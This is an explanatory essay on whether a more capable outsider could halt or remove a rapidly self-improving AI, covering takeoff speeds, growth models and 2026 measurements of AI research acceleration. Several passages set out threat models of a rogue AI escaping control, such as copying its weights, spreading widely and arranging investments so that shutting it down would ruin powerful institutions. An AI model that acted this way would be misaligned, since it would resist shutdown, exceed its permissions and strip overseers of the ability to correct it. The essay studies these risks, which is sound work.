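# Can an outside party with a capability lead stop a rapidly self-improving AI?

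## What does it mean to stop a self-improving AI from outside?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next. If the process ran fast enough, a system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before most of the world understood what had happened. Much of the writing on AI safety is about how the builders of such a system could keep it under control. A less common question is whether an outsider that is more capable than the self-improving system (the challenger) when the growth begins could halt that growth or take away the power the challenger has gained. The outsider could be a rival company, a government, a coalition or another AI.

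The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument for such growth in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit. The design work has to repeat, with each AI building another that is better at AI research, because otherwise there would be only a single jump.

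Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often forget this condition, which makes control depend on the machine itself. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted the passage in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), thought this too optimistic, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A more capable outsider is interesting because it might provide control that doesn't depend on the machine's docility or its builders' competence.

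Writers differ on how strictly they define "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" by that standard, although its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ord uses the term far more broadly, for cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to humans doing none, and includes gains that soon fizzle out. The broad definition is more useful for an outsider, because one that waited for full autonomy before paying attention would have lost much of its time to respond.

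### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by length. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom also defined crossover as the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The length of the takeoff largely determines which responses are possible. There is time for treaties and new institutions if it lasts decades, but only measures prepared beforehand can be used if it lasts a few days.

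Bostrom's other term, decisive strategic advantage, means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom holds that a project can reach this level if its capability lead over everyone else grows large enough, and that a faster takeoff widens the lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with rivalry between states, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, securing the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power. The advantage also depends on what others have. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

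By definition, an outsider cannot stop a challenger that holds a decisive strategic advantage. But the challenger could get out of reach much earlier. It can survive if it is too scattered to remove, or if removing it would require too great a sacrifice, and both can be true while it is still far too weak to rule anyone. The outsider's deadline therefore probably falls before the point that most of the literature on world domination focuses on. The outsider does not need a decisive advantage over the whole world to stop one challenger. With such an advantage, it could do more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a first developer that uses threats or military action to shut down every other AI programme.

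### Four meanings of "stop"

People who say that someone should stop a dangerous AI may mean any of four tasks, and we can infer little about the others from evidence that one is feasible.

Prevention means keeping rapid self-improvement from starting, and the clearest example is a moratorium between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model superpowers choosing between racing and pausing. It finds that a pause is not necessarily against a state's own interest, though there currently seems to be little room for one. According to Anthropic, a credible pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mostly change who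 leads. Prevention therefore depends on agreement and inspection, and little on a capability lead.

Halting interrupts growth already under way, for instance by cutting power to a data centre or sabotaging a training run. The challenger stays at whatever level it has reached, which counts as success only if that level is tolerable and nobody restarts the process.

Removal takes away power that the challenger has already gained, and there are reasons to expect it to be the hardest of the four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how people could use moderately capable AI to entrench complete control over a country or a company. A stronger AI developed later could not easily restore the balance, because the same people would control it. A similar problem arises if a challenger controls the production of its own successors. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn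 in a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Deterrence aims to discourage attempts to build such an AI. In the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Their threat is therefore only as credible as their ability to halt the project. It is also aimed at governments and developers who weigh consequences. Whether any threat would influence a rogue AI, one that already acts outside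 human control and against its developers' intentions, is a separate question.

### What the outsider would have to take away

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", split intelligence into capability and power, in a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Capability is roughly what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is its influence over the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress the long causal chain between a rise in capability and an effect on society. For a self-improving system, the steps in that chain are fairly concrete, and an outsider could undo some of them much more fully than others.

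Computing hardware is the easiest resource to recover, because whoever controls the site can cut the power or remove the chips. Money is the next easiest. A government can freeze accounts and block payments, but it cannot recover what the challenger has already spent. Access to other systems, meaning passwords, permissions and hidden footholds in other people's networks, can also be revoked in principle, but the defenders have to find each instance, and one they miss may be enough to let the challenger back in.

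Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are even harder to deal with because they are stored in a large file that can be copied. Deleting one copy leaves any others intact, and an outsider can rarely be certain that none exist. The outsider's own lead is also at risk, since a challenger might steal its model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if a well-resourced thief can steal weights, a huge lead is unlikely to last, because competitors may catch up by stealing the leader's model, as long as they have the skill to use and improve it.

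Research knowledge cannot be taken back. Once a system has found a cheaper way to train its successor, destroying the successor still leaves the method in logs, publications and the staff's memory. A second attempt can then start further ahead than the first did.

Human allies are the least like property. They include the staff who run the system, the investors who profit from it and the officials who have come to depend on it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as a case of a few hundred men with superior technology defeating empires of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had disease and many local rebels on their side. The reply was that an AI would have local help too, and might work behind the scenes as adviser to one human faction. The allies would not need to be conspirators. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*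 imagined a stock-trading AI whose investments are arranged so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, made a milder version of the point in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He said that there might be mechanisms for reversing course, but that people might be unwilling to use them because the benefits of cheap superintelligence would be hard to give up.

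### Who the outsider is, and what its lead is worth

A capability lead is how far the outsider is ahead of the challenger, expressed either as a ratio (twice as capable) or in months of progress (the follower is now where the leader was six months ago). When the pace of progress changes, the same lead in months becomes a different ratio. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months is a ratio of 2^(*L*/*d*). A follower three months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if the doubling time is six months, but only an eighth if it is one month. This is why Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

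That warning concerns a leader that is speeding up. Here, the challenger is behind and speeding up, so the outsider's one-year lead may be a year at the outsider's pace but only a few weeks at the challenger's. In either case, being first past some threshold matters little. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues, for example, that if China's AI always stays nearly as good as America's, China is unlikely to lose its power, no matter which country reaches superintelligence a week earlier.

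A large lead in capability does not in itself give a party more power or the authority to act. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet bomb programme, and whether it could have is debatable. One of Grace's readers thought the monopoly might have been enough for world domination, and another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace notes that a very capable AI may give no strategic advantage if different parties control its many copies, because the copies would not act as a unit.

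Outsiders differ mainly in which means of stopping an AI they lack. A rival company may have the best models and the staff best able to understand what the challenger is doing, but it has no right to enter a competitor's buildings or damage its machines. A state has police, courts and armed forces, but it may have no frontier AI of its own and no jurisdiction over the data centre in question. A coalition of states can reach more of the world's hardware, but its members have to agree first. Another AI might match the challenger's speed, which no group of people can, but it has only the access and authority that people give it or that it takes for itself, and it would be alarming if it took them for itself.

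### The race

In an invented case, an AI company called Harrow is two model generations ahead of its rival Pell, or about a year of work at Harrow's pace. An engineer leaves Pell and tells Harrow that Pell's newest system has been designing and running its own training experiments for three weeks. A round of improvement used to take Pell three months and now takes two weeks. The engineer is not sure that Pell's managers understand what the system is changing.

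Harrow has to detect the danger, decide what to do, act, and then keep the system from recovering. It has to do all of this within the intervention window, the time between the first usable sign of danger and the moment when the outsider can no longer win. Harrow hears nothing for the first three weeks, and the delay would have been longer if an engineer had not talked. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic observes, and their inputs are general-purpose.

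Deciding to act may take longer than detecting the problem. Harrow's managers could reasonably believe that their next model will keep them ahead, and they might take some time to give up that belief. Somani and colleagues report that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, so officials will have no agreed trigger if the managers go to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a scale of five warning levels, which helps, but measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment appear at level 4, and corrective measures no longer work at level 5. A government that waits for proof of harm is therefore acting at the last level where those measures can still work.

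Officials will also want to know whom they are dealing with. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many added that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. Judgements made in a game are weak evidence about what would be possible, but better evidence that officials would spend time working out who was responsible. In Harrow's case, the government would need to establish whether Pell's managers are in charge of the system, because a court order can stop managers but may not stop a system they no longer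 control.

Suppose the government is convinced and cuts the power to Pell's data centres in the sixth week. Pell's staff still know how the faster rounds worked, and someone may have a copy of the weights. Harrow and the government then have to watch for a restart indefinitely, and the restarted system would begin closer to Harrow in capability than the original was when its growth began.

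## How fast could such a system grow, and what would slow it?

Pell's system went from improving itself every three months to every two weeks. Harrow would want to know whether the next round will take two weeks again, one week, or a month because the easy gains are gone. Economists and computer scientists have modeled how this pace might change, and in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements that can be compared with those models.

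Most of the models start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here *A* is a measure of the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the general pace. The growth exponent *p* determines how much a gain in capability speeds up later gains. When *p* is 0, capability has no effect on the pace and grows linearly. When *p* is between 0 and 1, a more capable system improves faster, but less than proportionally, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *p* is 1, the doubling time stays constant, which is exponential growth. When *p* is above 1, doublings get faster, with each taking 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, or half as long when *p* is 2.

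Doubling times that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, so under the equation capability reaches infinity on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation will stop fitting before that date, and the practical question is how much capability grows while it still fits.

### Where the exponent comes from

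The usual derivation borrows from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed a model of how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for crowding. Doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The term β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, β alone rules out even exponential growth.

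AI changes what *L* is. If AI systems do the research, the supply of labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, *A*. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting CA for *L* in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, the same growth law applies, with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing scarcity of ideas slows it. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for instance, *p* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last.

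The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model, which Ord cites, instead combines human and AI labour, with the AI share rising over time. The derivation also treats *A* as efficiency, so the number of researchers explodes, but not their intelligence. Ord regards this as roughly a lower bound, since the AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent. The distinction would matter to an outsider, because an opponent with a hundred times as many copies of the same researcher is different from one with a better researcher.

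### What the history of software suggests

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate the strength of the feedback from past data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use a quantity *r*, the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the growth exponent, which is *p* here. In Jones's terms *r* is λ/β, and without crowding (λ = 1), p = 2 − 1/r. Both equal 1 at the same point, but above it *p* rises more slowly, so an *r* of 4 corresponds to a *p* of only 1.75.

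They explain the threshold with a toy example. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the pair takes three months to write them. If the one after that needs eighteen, the resulting four researchers take four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth fizzles out. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting shorter. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth speeds up only if the number of papers needed for a doubling rises by less than a factor of two each time.

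Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collect come from the research group Epoch AI. The last column below applies the conversion above.

| Field | Software doublings per doubling of effort (*r*) | Implied growth exponent (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 |
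| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

Eth and Davidson think the image-recognition figure is the most relevant to frontier AI. Its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with a fizzle. They advise great caution about the figure for algorithms in general, which is cruder. It compares efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

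They then adjust *r* upwards for two reasons. Fine-tuning and running models faster bring gains separate from those of better training methods, and including them might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Measures of efficiency also miss new capabilities, which might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that *r* is now between 1 and 4. Much of the upper part of that range depends on these two adjustments, which are based more on judgement than on measurement.

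Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, and that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling after automation takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. This counts as a fizzle, but capability still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. An outsider watching from a distance would find it hard to tell such a fizzle from an explosion during the first few months, and might not be much safer even if it could.

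### Does progress run out of compute?

The estimates for AI may overstate what researchers contributed, because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. More chips allow more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale also lets researchers find methods that nobody had looked for because they don't work at smaller scales. If the stock of chips stops growing, both sources of progress may disappear. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lower their guess for *r* to between about 0.5 and 2, which puts *p* between 0 and 1.5. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

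They also offer several reasons why fixed hardware might not be much of an obstacle. Efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same machines. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A vast AI workforce could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop each run once it has produced the important result. Research could also move towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompting or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

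I think the point about experiments needing fewer resources is a weaker argument against bottlenecks than it seems, because it depends on which experiments are useful.

If each generation's open questions arise only in the largest models, efficiency gains go into making those models larger, and fixed hardware still allows about the same number of full-scale experiments. The GPT-4 extrapolation has a similar limit, because OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform with more compute. That is easier than predicting whether a new method that fails in small models will work in large ones.

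Automated researchers and their experiments also compete for the same chips, but the simple equation ignores this by counting all compute as labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides a little evidence of how laboratories value the two. It reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. A team desperately short of compute for experiments would presumably offer less, though the trade was only hypothetical.

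Training time is a separate obstacle. The main training phase for the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for several months, and a successor isn't available until its training ends, however good the research behind it. Eth and Davidson respond that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

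### Generation time

Ord doubts that training times, or any other part of the cycle, can shrink that far. The growth law leaves out the fact that AI systems improve in rounds, and his paper is largely about this omission. Each version has to be finished before it can help build the next, and the time one full round takes is the generation time.

If each generation takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. A growth law with *p* = 2 produces a singularity when growth is continuous, but only doubly exponential growth when generations have a fixed length. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

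Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the times taken by successive rounds of self-improvement add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no singularity occurs however large the gain in each round. When the rounds shorten fast enough, even small, diminishing gains can produce a singularity, provided they add up without limit.

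In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster while running on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite. In practice, as Ord points out, each improvement in chips has needed more labour and capital than the last, and each new generation takes time to manufacture.

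Suppose instead that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, just under four years in total, and make the computers 32 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 each year. The limit removes the singularity, but it would be little help to an outsider that had spent the first four years deciding what to do.

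A round of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI research than in others. In Ord's examples, it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, months to improve training, and seconds for a system to redesign its own scaffolding. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would become faster than exponential as AI took over the work and shortened the rounds, then settle into a much quicker exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

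Nobody knows at what level of capability a self-improving AI would plateau. The limit could come from the training data, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, or shortcomings in the AI that started the process. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human level, since humans may just be the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. This is a problem for anyone trying to give a warning. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after looks like the start of a hyperbola, but the same pattern could continue forever without a singularity. He suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times. He adds that AI progress could be dangerously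 fast without any explosion, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

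Much of the public case for accelerating AI progress rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

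Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most useful for judging whether growth can keep accelerating. METR reports that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view.

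ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the same secrecy would hide an intelligence explosion from an outsider. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

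Staff at Anthropic report much larger effects than those measured by the benchmarks. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If a twelvefold rise in effective labour only doubled the pace of progress, λ in Jones's equation would be about 0.28 or a little higher, which would mean severe crowding or a bottleneck somewhere else. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because its own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

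Counting output also has problems, because the amount of code alone cannot show how much AI speeds up coding or how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic's researchers produce about eight times as much code as before, and in July METR (2026) worked out two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little while other work holds up progress. Or it may have sped up coding much less, with the extra code worth a lot.

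Controlled trials avoid some of these difficulties but struggle to keep up with new tools. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and estimated that developers from the original group now finished 18% sooner with AI, though the confidence interval still included a small slowdown. Selection effects made the result weak evidence, and METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks its sample missed.

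OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates vary widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may also reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

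A rise in completed tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the models themselves are improving faster, and OpenAI's figures for model progress are less dramatic than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the company's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same report. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the comparison may understate the change because the two periods overlap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes one way large gains on some tasks could produce a small gain overall. As AI takes over the tasks it does well, the tasks it does badly take up a growing share of researchers' time.

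Faster progress does not prove feedback either. Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to the history of four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate straight lines fit best, and the speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single invention can raise the slope once, whereas a feedback loop with *p* above 1 would keep raising it. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

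People still supply most of the ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited humans with all the main ideas behind its two latest models, while some of those working on the first stage said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. As long as people supply most of the ideas, a round of improvement cannot be much shorter than the time they need to decide what to try plus the time the training run takes. One researcher who works on the first stage of training claimed to still be better than the AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last long.

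## How long does a lead last against a system that grows faster?

In the invented case, Harrow is two model generations ahead of Pell and takes about six months over each generation. Pell's system now finishes a round of improvement every two weeks. If each round gained as much as one of Harrow's generations, Pell would catch up a little over four weeks after the fast rounds began, before the government cut its power in the sixth week. If each round gained only a quarter as much, Pell would need about 23 weeks. Harrow knows how often the rounds come but not how much each one gains, so it cannot tell whether it has months left to act or Pell has already caught up.

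The same calculation works for smooth growth, using the growth law dA/dt = kA^p. The numbers below are illustrations of how the law behaves, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *p* for a system that does all of its own research.

### When the challenger draws level

Under exponential growth (*p* = 1), suppose the outsider starts *L* times as capable as the challenger. The challenger grows at rate *g* and the outsider at a lower rate *h*. The challenger then draws level after

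t = ln L / (g − h)

A system that grows faster therefore eventually overtakes the outsider, however large the lead *L* is. The time a lead lasts is proportional to its logarithm, so squaring the lead only doubles the time. If the system's capability doubles every month and the outsider's stays the same, an eightfold lead lasts three months and an eightyfold lead lasts 6.3 months.

Suppose the outsider's capability doubles every six months, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's figure for the efficiency of language models, and the challenger's doubles every month. Each month, the challenger makes six months of progress at the outsider's pace, while the outsider makes one. The lead shrinks by five months each month, so a one-year lead lasts 2.4 months.

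When *p* is above 1, a larger lead adds even less time before the challenger catches up, at least if the outsider's capability stays fixed. The table shows how many months the challenger takes to catch up if its first doubling takes one month.

| Challenger's growth | Eightfold lead | Eightyfold lead | Longest any lead can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (*p* = 1) | 3 | 6.3 | No limit |
| *p* = 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
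| *p* = 2 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2 |

At *p* = 2, the first three doublings take a month, half a month and a quarter of a month, which uses up the eightfold lead. A further tenfold increase, which uses up the eightyfold lead, takes about another week. No lead can last beyond two months, when the equation reaches its singularity. This is an extreme case, since *p* always stays below 2 in Jones's model.

Ord expects a floor on generation time, which would restore some of the value of a large lead. If no doubling can take less than a quarter of a month, growth at *p* = 2 becomes exponential after the third doubling. The eightyfold lead then lasts about 2.6 months, and the extra tenfold adds 25 days instead of seven.

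An outsider that knows the size of its remaining lead but not the growth exponent could also easily overestimate how long that lead will last. Six weeks into the race at *p* = 2, an outsider that began eight times as capable as the challenger is still twice as capable, but the challenger will catch up in about a week. If the challenger instead grew exponentially, doubling every month, a twofold lead would last another month.

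### When the outsider is growing too

The outsider's position is much better if it grows by the same law. With *p* above 1, a more capable system also has a higher growth rate, so the challenger must overcome both the outsider's head start and its faster growth. The equation would take each one's capability to infinity on a particular date, and the challenger overtakes only if its date comes first. For that, its constant *k* must be more than L^(p−1) times the outsider's.

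For an eightfold lead, that factor is 8 at *p* = 2 but only about 1.5 at *p* = 1.2. In Jones's model, *k* is proportional to C^λ, where C is compute. If λ is 0.5 and *p* is 1.2, an otherwise equal challenger needs about 2.3 times the outsider's compute to overcome an eightfold lead, and about 5.8 times to overcome an eightyfold lead. Such differences in compute between a large and a small laboratory are quite possible.

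If the constants are equal, the leader's relative advantage grows. Suppose *p* is 2, the follower needs six months for its first doubling, and the leader starts twice as capable. The leader is three times as capable after three months and seven times as capable after five. The follower always reaches each level exactly six months after the leader, but that fixed delay corresponds to a growing ratio between their capabilities.

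Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential and each country's growth depends on its own output, the larger economy grows at a faster rate and eventually produces almost all output.

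Davidson then argues that when countries trade, what matters is the size of the trading bloc rather than of each country, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with one another. Outside laboratories might likewise pool their chips and research. They would then count as one larger system, and with *p* above 1 they would grow faster as well as have a larger lead. But they would have to share their best methods with competitors, and they might not agree to do so until the challenger was already close.

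All this assumes the outsider has automated its research as fully as the challenger. An outsider whose progress still depends on human researchers may grow exponentially at best. A challenger with *p* above 1 will then overtake it from any starting point, unless the challenger's growth levels off first. The outsider could respond by speeding up its own AI, but that would create a second rapidly self-improving system to worry about.

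### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual, or "soft", takeoff. He was answering people who thought this would require a sudden jump. He imagined a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for a decisive advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

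In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of the original essay's argument and recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time its rivals need to catch up, which shrinks when innovation speeds up.

Suppose two laboratories each produce ten important ideas a year and one is ten ideas ahead, which gives it a one-year lead. If both become ten times as fast, the leader is still ten ideas ahead, but the follower now needs only about five weeks to produce as many. The lead required for a decisive advantage has become ten times shorter in clock time, but so has the lead the laboratory has. The original argument shortened only the required lead. Kokotajlo still thought that a soft takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, but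 he concluded that such an advantage tends to be less likely when the takeoff is spread across many projects.

The growth law appears to give the opposite answer, since the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows when both follow the same law with *p* above 1. The results differ because under the growth law each system's pace depends on its own capability, so the follower speeds up only as its own capability rises, whereas in Kokotajlo's corrected version faster innovation reaches everyone at about the same time.

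Today's AI industry is somewhere between the two. Anyone can buy a good coding agent, so much of the speed-up reaches a follower's engineers as soon as the leader starts selling its tools. But the highest estimates of AI's effect on productivity at Anthropic came from staff using its most capable internal model, which competitors could not use. An outsider that wanted to keep its lead over a challenger would have reason to keep its best research tools to itself. That would reduce its revenue, and it might find out too late which of its customers was the challenger.

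### How large the leads are now

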